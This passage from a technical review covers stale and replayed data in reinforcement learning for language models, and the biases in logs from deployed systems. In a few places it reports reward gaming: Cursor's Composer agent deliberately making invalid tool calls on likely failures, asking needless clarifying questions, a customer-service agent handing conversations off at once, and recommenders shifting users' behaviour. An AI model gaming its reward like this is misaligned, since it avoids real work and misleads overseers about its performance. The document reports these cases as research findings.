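Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, looked for a warning sign of collapse while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They used a lag of up to ten updates and whole-response weights capped at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the policy moved rapidly away from the one generating the responses, and reward and test accuracy dropped sharply. The same sequence appeared with a smaller model on school mathematics and in arithmetic puzzles, while stable runs kept a high effective sample size.

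This order of events supports their explanation that a few heavily weighted responses dominate the updates. But the effective sample size also falls when the two policies move apart for other reasons, so the drop could be an early symptom rather than the cause.

Their method, VCPO (Variance Controlled Policy Optimization), takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low. It borrows a rule of thumb from large-batch training, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, and replaces the batch size with the effective one:

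η_eff = η · √(ρ_off/ρ_on)

Here ρ_off is the effective sample size of the current batch as a share of its actual size, and ρ_on is the same share measured at the start with fresh samples. If the share is 0.9 with fresh samples and falls to 0.1, the learning rate drops to a third. VCPO calculates the share from the uncapped weights, so capping does not mask a fall in the effective sample size.

VCPO also changes the baseline, the number it subtracts from each reward. Huang and colleagues derive the value that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

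b = Σᵢ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²Rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ²‖gᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient direction of response i, wᵢ its weight and Rᵢ its reward. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and gradients of equal length. The ordinary baseline is the mean reward, 0.25, so the first response contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and each of the others −0.25. The new baseline is 9/12 = 0.75, which makes the contributions 0.75 and −0.75, and no single response dominates.

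Because VCPO caps its weights, its baseline can also shift the average gradient. Calculating the baseline from the same batch adds another small bias. The extra calculation made each training step 19 per cent longer.

The table compares VCPO with synchronous training. The third task required the model to reason using tools, with up to 12,000 tokens and five tool calls per response.

| Task | Largest lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | VCPO GPU hours |
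|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO also stayed stable at a lag of 128 and matched synchronous training. This tested its robustness, but a lag that long has no practical benefit in this system because the speedup had already levelled off at a lag of ten.

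The tool-use run matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. It needed fewer updates, 220 instead of 300, and each update took about 45 per cent less computing time, so overlapping generation with training does not explain the whole difference. The AIME, a competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the gap in accuracy is about a third of a problem.

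### Why the limit differs between experiments

In the tool-use task, training with whole-response weights limited only by a cap collapsed at a lag of two updates, while M2PO worked at a lag of 256 in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO, which limits the geometric mean of the token ratios, was stable though less accurate at a lag of 256, but Huang and colleagues found that it did not reliably prevent collapse at a lag of 12. A lag that is safe in one system can therefore be unsafe in another.

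How much staleness training can tolerate depends partly on the learning rate. Song and colleagues studied GRPO without additional corrections for staleness and found that the lag and the learning rate together determine whether training is stable. In their model, the error in a stale gradient points in the direction the policy has just moved. If successive updates keep a similar direction, each one reinforces the next. Above a threshold set by the learning rate and the average lag, this drift sustains itself.

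In this account, self-reinforcing bias causes collapse, whereas Huang and colleagues attribute it to variance. Both explanations can be right because they concern different weights. GRPO's token weights suffer mainly from bias, and whole-response weights mainly from variance. Limiting variance alone may therefore not be enough to keep training stable.

Song and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate can delay the collapse without preventing it. A short run may therefore look stable only because it ended before the collapse. This weakens the evidence from short runs, including those of Huang and colleagues, which lasted 220 to 400 updates in the comparisons above.

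### Responses that wait in a queue

Li and colleagues measured the effect of much smaller lags in a September 2026 study, which splits staleness into generation lag and waiting lag. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using only responses up to a fixed number of updates old. Larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates.

They also found that much of the waiting is avoidable, because a backlog of finished responses adds to the lag without speeding up the trainer. Their method, PACE, discards the surplus. If the queue holds 500 responses and the target is 400, the intended rejection rate is 20 per cent, with some smoothing over time.

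PACE chooses which responses to reject by adding the waiting lag to a reduced generation lag. The reduction is larger when the newer model's probabilities for the text written before it took over are closer to the recorded ones. Suppose a long response has a generation lag of six updates and a waiting lag of one. If the newer model gives the earlier text almost the same probabilities as those recorded, PACE may treat the response as little more than one update old instead of seven.

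The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of competition problems. The single-turn column is for an 8-billion-parameter model and the tool-use column is for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Single turn | Several turns with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| M2PO | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| PACE, ranking by total lag | 39.2 | 45.8 |
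| PACE, ranking by adjusted lag | 41.3 | 47.9 |

M2PO improved on plain asynchronous training but did not match synchronous training, even though the lags were far smaller than 256. This may be partly because each score is the best within 300 updates, and Zheng and colleagues had reported that M2PO starts slowly and catches up later. The models and the underlying training method also differed from theirs. Still, the result shows that M2PO does not match training on fresh data in every system.

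The comparison by total lag supports the point that update counts measure policy distance poorly. In the single-turn task, the same rejection rule gained two points when it accounted for how much the probabilities had changed. But the filter discards responses that the system has already generated, and it favours text to which the newer model still assigns high probability, so the remaining samples no longer follow the old policy's distribution.

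PACE kept most of the speed of asynchronous training. In a timing test on six processors, an update took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 seconds without the filter and 97 seconds with synchronous training. In the single-turn task, PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47 per cent less processor time.

### Longer agent tasks

Staleness did more damage when the model used tools. Without a filter, asynchronous training lowered scores by 4.7 points in single-turn mathematics and 15.8 points in the tool-use task. The models differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but small differences between policies can also compound over longer interactions. Waiting for a complete group of answers also takes longer when one of them needs many tool calls. This is one reason *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) abandons GRPO's groups and trains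 on single attempts.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a ten-day replication in which an AI agent trained models of two sizes on agent tasks. At both sizes, uncorrected training on stale samples collapsed beyond a certain lag, while training with an importance-sampling correction stayed stable.

Evolution strategies train a model without importance weights. They make random changes to the model's parameters, score each altered copy on the task, and move the model towards the changes that scored well. In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026), half of the copies came from the current model and half from a mixture of versions up to 128 updates old. The final score was 66.4 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for synchronous training.

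In a harsher test in a simulated online shop, every copy after the first round came from an old version, and the lag rose in stages from 1 to 128. The model still improved steadily and finished 3.9 points below synchronous training after 200 updates. Losses of four to six points are too large to call "nearly free", but the method did not collapse at lags that have made policy-gradient runs fail. Both tests are harder than a constant lag, because the source of old samples either returns to the starting model each time the lag increases or mixes very old versions with new ones.

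### Replaying recent responses

The lags discussed so far are a side effect of keeping processors busy. A system can also store responses and train on them again, but as of mid-2026 this was uncommon. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as "overwhelmingly on-policy".

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, take half of each batch's questions from a buffer. The buffer stores a question, with all its answers, advantages and original token probabilities, only if some of the answers were right and others wrong. It holds 256 or 512 questions and deletes the oldest first, so most of its contents are only a few steps old.

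Sun and colleagues' full method reached GRPO's final accuracy in 23 to 62 per cent less time, but it also selects questions of medium difficulty. Replay shortens each step. With the smallest model, generating answers took about 47 per cent of a normal step, so halving the number of new answers should save about 23 per cent. The selection procedure needs answers to 256 reference questions every second step, which adds back about 12 per cent. The net saving should then be about 12 per cent, and the measured saving was 11.7 per cent. When they added replay to a run that already used question selection, training time fell by about 20 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The runs lasted only 60 steps, or 480 updates.

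### Replaying the successes of a finished run

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reuse responses from an earlier training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, had it write 64 answers to every question, and kept the correct ones. They then restarted training from the original model. For each question, the new run generated 16 fresh answers and added two stored correct answers, which never expired.

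The stored answers help most on questions the new model cannot yet solve. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Adding two correct stored answers raises the mean reward to 0.11, which gives the correct answers an advantage of +2.83 and the wrong ones −0.35.

With replay, the best accuracy rose from 38.2 to 39.9 per cent on AIME 2024, from 19.8 to 22.3 on AIME 2025, and from 77.0 to 82.2 on AMC 2023. The model matched the best AIME 2024 score of the run without replay at step 135 instead of step 380. Adding failed answers to the store brought no measurable gain.

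Those 135 steps don't include the 400 steps of the first run or the 64 answers per question, so RLEP saves computation only for a developer who already has a finished run. Its stored answers also come from a more capable policy than the one being trained, at least at first, so the method is more like learning from a teacher than from one's own past. The results are therefore weak evidence of how long ordinary old responses stay useful.

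### Priority with a loss of freshness

Classical replay often samples the most surprising experiences more frequently. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works badly for language models, because an old response keeps its high priority long after the model has changed. Their method, FreshPER, stores up to 50,000 complete episodes with their rewards and token probabilities, and gives each one the priority

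|reward| · exp(−age/τ)

With their usual τ of 500 steps, the priority halves every 347 steps. To justify the exponential decay, they show that the effective sample size is at most n · exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between the old and current policies, and assume that this divergence grows in proportion to the sample's age. This assumption is a simplification, because the growth rate varies with the learning rate and the task.

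The table gives the best score in each run. The Sokoban puzzles score from −1 to 3, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Fresh only | Priority without ageing | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
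| FrozenLake, text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry with diagrams | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Comparing the two replay columns is more informative than comparing FreshPER with fresh-only training, because both replay methods make the same number of updates. Without ageing, replay did worse than no replay on every task. FreshPER makes two extra updates from the buffer after each round of new episodes, so its gain over fresh-only training combines the benefit of old data with that of more training. The smallest gains may also be noise. In a separate test of text FrozenLake with τ = 500, FreshPER's best score was 0.266, below the fresh-only score in the table.

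The best rate of ageing depended on the task. On simple Sokoban, the score was 2.30 with τ = 500, 1.50 with τ = 1,000, and −0.90 with τ = 1,500, which was as bad as no ageing. On text FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 gave the highest score. Replay did not help on two tasks that the model could already solve or learned quickly.

### Priority with an age limit

Yoo and colleagues store answers individually instead of in whole groups, and delete them after a fixed age. They sample the remaining answers in proportion to the square root of the advantage's absolute value. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so they replay the correct answer about 2.6 times as often as any one wrong answer. Each batch keeps all its new answers and adds half as many old ones.

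The experiment tested four limits on sample age with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "At least one correct" is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 8 or 16 attempts.

| Age limit | Average accuracy | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.75 | 27.64 |
| 1 step | 16.49 | 29.59 |
| 10 steps | 16.58 | 32.35 |
| 60 steps | 15.28 | 26.66 |

With a limit of 60 steps, replay did worse than no replay, although clipping affected fewer than 1% of replayed tokens. Each row is a single run, so the small differences in accuracy are uncertain. The stored advantages also go stale, because an answer that was once a rare success may have since become common.

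When samples could be at most ten steps old, average accuracy over three runs per condition rose by about 0.6 points for the two smaller models and 1.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation between runs of the 4-billion-parameter model was 2.3 points with replay and 1.0 without. Simple forms of replay with the same age limit lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.8 points. A single run of an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

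Yoo and colleagues also compared methods at equal computation, which few other replay studies do. Their method trains on more tokens at each step, so after 200 steps it has used 1.29 times as much computation for learning as the other method. At that point, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method was 2.05 points ahead on four competition sets. Its lead was less than half as large, at 0.75 points, when both methods had trained on the same number of tokens.

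### How much of a batch should be old?

The replay methods above use very different shares of old data: a ninth of each group in RLEP, a third of each batch for Yoo and colleagues, and half for Sun and colleagues. None of these experiments shows what share would be best for other models and tasks.

Reusing a fixed share of old responses may be the wrong goal. When Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses with a 4-billion-parameter model, learning slowed and final accuracy fell, even though the old responses were only one step old. Their own system adjusts the mixture of fresh, stale and replayed responses at every step. On both mathematics and agent tasks, it processed up to 2.06 times as many training samples per unit of time as existing systems, with similar or better accuracy. That figure includes replayed responses, which don't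 have to be generated again, so it measures speed rather than how much the model learns from each sample. Tian and colleagues separate the two by defining overall performance as throughput multiplied by the improvement per sample.

Old answers can also help without contributing to the gradient. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments with eight answers per question. One, two or four were new, and the rest were the most recent earlier attempts at the same question. The old answers served only to calculate the advantages of the new ones. On two sets of mathematics problems, this performed about as well as the best settings without replay.

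This use avoids most of the difficulties of off-policy learning. The new answers come from the current policy, so they need no importance weights. The old answers' rewards are already stored, so their average is a constant, and subtracting it from a new answer's reward does not bias the gradient, even if the model has already trained on the old answers. Including the new answer's own reward in the average only makes the update slightly smaller. An outdated average therefore adds variance rather than bias, apart from a small effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. However, reusing the old answers this way does not train the model on them directly, so it cannot recover a rare success that the current policy no longer produces.

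## Does the analysis hold for logs of a deployed system's dealings with people?

The logs of a chatbot or a coding assistant record people's behaviour as well as the system's. Importance weights correct for changes in what the system does, but not for changes in who uses it, how those people respond, or how the operator turns their responses into a reward. These changes bias the estimates, and collecting more old records does not reduce that bias.

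### The four factors in a log entry

Let x be a request, including whatever matters about the person who makes it, a the system's answer, u the person's response, and r the reward. The probability of a log entry is a product of four factors:

P(x) · π(a | x) · P(u | x, a) · P(r | x, a, u)

The probability of a logged exchange has four factors: who asks for what, what the system does, how the person responds, and how the operator scores the exchange. If only the policy changes, the other three factors cancel and leave the usual weight, π(a | x)/b(a | x). If any of those three also changes, the correct weight includes a ratio for it too. The operator can calculate the ratio for the policy, but the ratio for people's responses depends on how they will react to a system they have not yet used.

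Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, relied on this cancellation to study advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each page view involves a long chain of steps, including the user's search, the advertisers' bids, an auction and the user's clicks. To predict the effect of changing one step, they needed only that step's probabilities. They chose the reserve, the minimum score an ad needs for a prominent place on the page. On each page view, they multiplied the reserve by a random number, usually between 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded that number. The page's weight was the number's density under the new setting divided by its density under the old one.

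With 22 million pages, this gives precise estimates for moderate changes. Lowering the average reserve by 18 per cent gives a chi-square divergence of about 0.55 and an effective sample size of 14 million pages. Halving the reserve would reduce the effective sample size to about 100,000. Bottou and colleagues also lowered the reserve by about 18 per cent on a second set of pages, and the measured results closely matched the predictions.

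However, they assigned individual page views, not people, to the two settings, so the same person could see both kinds of page and had little chance to get used to the new one. They did this deliberately to find out what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", a condition they call an isolation assumption. The match confirms that weights can correct for the system's own behaviour, but it is not evidence about a permanent change that affects everyone.

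### Changed users and requests

Suppose 20 per cent of a coding assistant's users are beginners, who approve of 50 per cent of its answers, while experienced users approve of 80 per cent. Average approval is 74 per cent. If a cheaper subscription raises the beginners' share to 60 per cent, average approval falls to 62 per cent, even though the assistant and each group's approval rate are unchanged.

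The operator can correct the old log by weighting each beginner's record by 3 and each experienced user's record by 0.5. Calculating these weights requires a count of the new users but not their responses. The correction works only if the log records who is a beginner and the new beginners respond like the earlier ones.

The system may also cause the change itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. In one of the paper's examples, a news outlet's inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, which can look like an improvement in the system that recommends the articles. Departures can distort a chatbot's ratings in the same way. If 700 of its 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of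 the dissatisfied ones leave, satisfaction rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent without any improvement in the answers.

### Users who adapt to the system

Suppose the users in a log approve of long answers 60 per cent of the time and short ones 50 per cent, and the old policy gave each kind equally often. A new policy makes 90 per cent of its answers long. Reweighting the log gives a predicted approval rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59, up from 0.55 under the old policy. But users tire of long answers once nearly every answer is long, and their approval of them falls to 40 per cent. The true rate is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41.

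More old data makes this wrong estimate look more certain. A thousand records give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.64, and 100,000 records narrow it to between 0.585 and 0.595. Beyond about twenty records, the squared bias exceeds the variance. The usual warning signs are also missing, because the weights are only 1.8 and 0.2 and the effective sample size is 61 per cent of the log.

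Bottou and colleagues calculate two intervals so that an operator can tell what kind of data to collect next. One reflects the limited number of records and shrinks as the log grows. The other reflects actions the old system tried too rarely and shrinks only if the system explores more. In this example both would be narrow, because neither accounts for people's reactions. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other signs of satisfaction, such as human judges' ratings of the ads' relevance.

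In principle, weights can account for people's adaptation if the operator treats each person's whole history as one trajectory. A user's growing impatience is then part of the environment's response to the system's actions. But this brings back the curse of horizon. In the example, each answer multiplies the expected squared weight by 1.64, so it reaches about 20,000 after twenty answers. Bottou and colleagues consider it feasible to model a thirty-minute session this way, but not several weeks. Treating each person's history separately also leaves out what people learn from one another.

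### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. Their first example is a bank that expects a customer to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of the data after the deployment of a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is

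PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one data point. The parameters appear twice, because the model makes the predictions and also influences the outcomes. Ordinary retraining ignores that influence. It takes data produced under the old model and looks for the model that fits them best. If this process settles, the result is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data that it would produce. The model with the lowest such loss is performatively optimal.

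Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent after a forecast of 50 per cent, and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast. Retraining raises the forecast from 50 per cent to 70, then 74, then 74.8, until it settles at 75 per cent, where it matches the true chance. A forecast of 83 per cent would be wrong, since the true chance would then be 77 per cent, but its expected squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

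Retraining provably converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

The long-answer example can go wrong in both ways. Suppose approval of short answers stays at 50 per cent, while approval of long answers falls linearly from 60 per cent when half the answers are long to 40 per cent when 90 per cent are. A system that gradually shifts towards the better-rated length stops when 70 per cent of its answers are long, because both lengths then have 50 per cent approval. Its overall approval rate has by then fallen from 55 to 50 per cent. The best share of long answers is 35 per cent, which gives an approval rate of 56 per cent. If each version instead gives 90 per cent of its answers in whichever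 length users last preferred, the system alternates forever between mostly long and mostly short answers.

This happens even with fresh data. When half the answers are long, approval in data from the current policy is ten points higher for long answers than for short ones, so the policy gradient favours increasing the share of long answers. But raising that share from 50 to 60 per cent would lower overall approval from 55 to 53 per cent. The gradient estimate uses on-policy data and needs no importance weights, but it has the wrong sign because it treats people's responses as fixed when the policy changes.

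The theory covers changes in who uses a system as well as in how they respond. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that in the standard formulation, deployment can change both the inputs and the outcomes for a given input. However, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, which excludes users who remember earlier versions. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions of the theory, including one in which users lose trust in the system when its predictions are inaccurate. Retraining still converges in that case if people do not react too strongly.

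An operator can predict people's reactions if it can model them, as Bottou and colleagues do for advertisers. They assume that each advertiser has found the bid that best balances the value of clicks against their price, and infer what a click is worth to that advertiser. They can then calculate how bids would shift after a small change in the auction. The method needs data from a period when bids have settled, and it does not extend to large changes. It also relies on advertisers having a simple financial goal, and there is no comparable formula for predicting when a chatbot's users will lose patience.

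### When changing people improves the score

In the coin example, the best forecast lowered its error by making the coin more predictable. Krueger and colleagues ask when a learning system will do the same to people. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

The test for this was a task in which a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero is best for the current round. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round, which lowers future errors. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this, because each update is based only on the current error.

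The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This procedure compares learners after many rounds, so those whose earlier actions had made later rounds easier could score best and be copied. In a simulated news service, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

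Companies also choose between versions of their systems. A developer that keeps the version with the best ratings after weeks of use may favour one that has changed its users, even if each training update considers only immediate responses. The experiments with simulated users show that such selection can have this effect, but they don't measure how common it is in practice.

### Changed reward rules

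An operator that computes rewards from the log can rescore old records when it changes the reward. Suppose a coding assistant earned a reward if its edit was still in place after an hour, and the operator now wants edits to last a day. The old records remain usable if the log tracked each file for a day, though the operator must also recalculate the advantages because the average reward has changed. If the log stopped after an hour, no weighting of the records can recover whether an edit lasted a day.

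In customer service, what counts as a correct answer changes whenever the company revises its refund or compensation rules. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe an agent for Meituan's food-delivery business that receives the current rules as part of its input. They judge each recorded failure by the rules in force at the time and keep those rules in the training example. Training on an old record can then still teach the model to follow the rules it is given, even if the company has since replaced the rules in that record. A change in the reward rule becomes a change in the request, which is easier to handle. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they argue for the benefit of mixing old and new rules but have not measured it.

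### Missing probabilities and hidden causes

If a log omits the old policy's probabilities, the operator can try to estimate them. For instance, if half of all similar requests received a long answer, the estimated probability of a long answer is about 0.5. These estimates are reliable only if the log contains everything that influenced both the system's choice and the person's response.

Bottou and colleagues found an example in Bing's records of how logs can mislead. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5 per cent of pages where the system expected many clicks on the top ad, and on 6.2 per cent of other pages. The pattern reversed when the researchers separated the pages by the expected clicks on the second ad, so the overall figures don't show that a popular top ad helps the one below it.

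| Expected clicks on the top ad | All pages | Second ad's expected clicks low | Second ad's expected clicks high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

This is probably because people who are looking for something to buy click on more ads everywhere on the page. Another cause that nobody recorded could reverse the conclusion again. Randomisation avoids this problem because a random number drawn by the system cannot depend on what the user wants.

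A language model that samples its tokens already randomises its answers to a given prompt, so the operator only has to save the probabilities. But if the model always picks the most probable token, the log contains no alternatives to learn from. The choice of model may also not be random. If a product sends difficult requests to its larger model, that model can have a lower approval rate than the smaller one even if it is better at every kind of request.

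### Filtered records

A training set usually leaves out part of the log, and the missing records often differ from the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of users are satisfied but only 5 per cent of them leave a rating, while 20 per cent of the dissatisfied users do. Half of all ratings are then negative. Importance weights do not correct this, because they depend on how often each policy gives an answer, not on how often people rate it. Jiang and colleagues decided against using customers' ratings as a reward partly because most customers leave none. The ratings also depend on things the agent does not control, such as late couriers and the food itself.

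Discarding records of one kind can even teach a model to produce more of them. Composer, a coding agent made by the company Cursor, calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues at first dropped every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the dropped examples never received a negative reward.

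Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20 per cent of the time. A genuine attempt then gets −0.6 on average, while an attempt that the operator discards has no effect on training, as if its reward were 0. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and invalid calls, which are discarded, more likely. The developers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

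Composer learned a second way to avoid penalties, which was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them. Without a change, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

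A similar problem arose in one of CARE's training experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of the agent to prefer corrected decisions over its original mistakes, and it began handing customers over to human staff in its first reply. Only 1.88 per cent of its test conversations contained a confirmed fault, because such short conversations leave few chances for error. But it passed 15.1 per cent of the simulated cases, down from 95.2 per cent before this training.

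Developers also filter logs on purpose. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that users eventually wrote where the model had made a suggestion. Sometimes the right response is to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one such case for every ten with code worked best, because a larger share made the model too reluctant to offer suggestions. The adjusted training data no longer reflect how often users wanted no suggestion.

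CARE's developers can inspect only some conversations closely, because doing so takes a lot of resources. They choose the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones and a few that look harmless. Inspecting only the most suspicious conversations would limit the training data to the kinds of failure that the screening model already detects.

### Retraining within hours

Cursor reduces the age of its data by releasing new versions quickly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

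The company wants fresh data because each update makes the previous samples off-policy. Releasing a new version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to the company, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests was the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. The company does not describe this as a controlled comparison, so changes in the users or their work may have contributed.

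During Composer's five-hour cycle, tests check that the new version is no worse than the last. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch. They expect older data to cause further problems, including a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also reports no results for a version of Tab or Composer trained on older logs, so the benefit of the short cycle itself is unknown.

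A five-hour cycle keeps the data close to the current policy and the current users. But people may take weeks to change their habits, and we cannot use data from the last five hours to predict how they will respond later. The cycle may also become harder to maintain, because users now respond to Composer's edits within an hour, but the developers expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result.

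### Learning from archives and in slower rounds

Other developers work with older logs but avoid training on the recorded actions. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Learn-to-Ask, a method Alibaba used to train an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and recommends non-prescription medicines. The data are a fixed archive of conversations led by human experts. At each point in a successful conversation, a language model lists what the expert went on to find out. The model being trained then writes its own question, and receives a reward for asking about something on the list and for stopping when the expert had nothing left to ask.

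The current model generates these questions, so they need no importance weights. But the conversation before each question always comes from an expert, so the model is never trained on the situations its own questions would create. Using only successful conversations also leaves out evidence about which questions tend to precede failure.

Alibaba tested the assistant for four weeks alongside its previous model. Wei and colleagues report that 88 per cent of the assistant's questions were good. They also report that its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in historical data from a separate service staffed by people. This second comparison was not with the previous model, and differences between the customers of the two services could explain part of the gap.

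Tencent's results for Echo have a similar weakness. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the developers were changing several parts of the training process during that time.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that collects new experience in rounds. In each round, the current model acts and then writes down general lessons from the records. It then trains to respond without the lessons as it would with them in its prompt. During this training it writes new responses to recorded situations, so only the situations come from the version that began the round.

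In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a small model's success rate rose from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with lessons from its own records, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model's records. So it can matter which model gathered the experience, even when training does not reuse its recorded actions. But both test environments were simple text games at Microsoft Research, and a game's rules do not change in response to the player, so the results are not evidence about users who adapt.

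CARE follows a similar cycle with real customers. An outside model finds the agent's first wrong decision in each failed conversation and writes a correction. The agent then makes a new decision at that point, and a frozen copy of the agent, which has been shown the correction, guides the update. Each version served some of the customers for one to two weeks, while GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace, served the rest. The table shows the difference in the share of four- or five-star ratings, and the share of simulated test conversations with a confirmed fault.

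| CARE version | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (percentage points) | Test conversations with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | −4.6 | 6.42% |
| After round 1 | −8.0 | 4.35% |
| After round 2 | −4.9 | 4.72% |
| After round 3 | −3.1 | 4.47% |
| After round 4 | +0.3 | 4.11% |
| After round 5 | +1.7 | 1.97% |

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is useful because both models faced the same changes in the rules, the customers' requests and the surrounding software between periods. The last two differences in satisfaction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85 and p = 0.47), so the agent matched GPT-5.4 but did not demonstrably beat it.

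The fault rates come from 559 simulated cases that the developers kept separate from the training failures, so the rates avoid reuse bias. The final rate corresponds to 11 conversations. Meituan's team produced all these figures and has not yet measured how closely its simulated customers resemble real ones.

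## What happens when a model imitates its own past outputs without weights?

A developer can also retrain a model on its old outputs without importance weights. The simplest method is to discard the bad outputs and train the model to reproduce the rest as if a person had written them. No step divides by a small probability, so no single sample can dominate a batch. But this method trains the model toward a different policy from the one that earns the most reward, and its sampling errors can build up over repeated rounds instead of averaging out.

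### Imitating only the successes

Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. It uses one correct method with probability 0.08 and a rarer correct method with probability 0.02. If it learns to imitate its successes exactly, it will use the first method with probability 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. This is the old policy conditioned on success:

π₊(y) = π₀(y) · P(success | y)/ρ

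where π₀ is the old policy and ρ is its success rate. The importance weight of an old sample for this target is P(success | y)/ρ, which is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. Discarding the failures therefore does the weighting, and the effective sample size is the number of successes.

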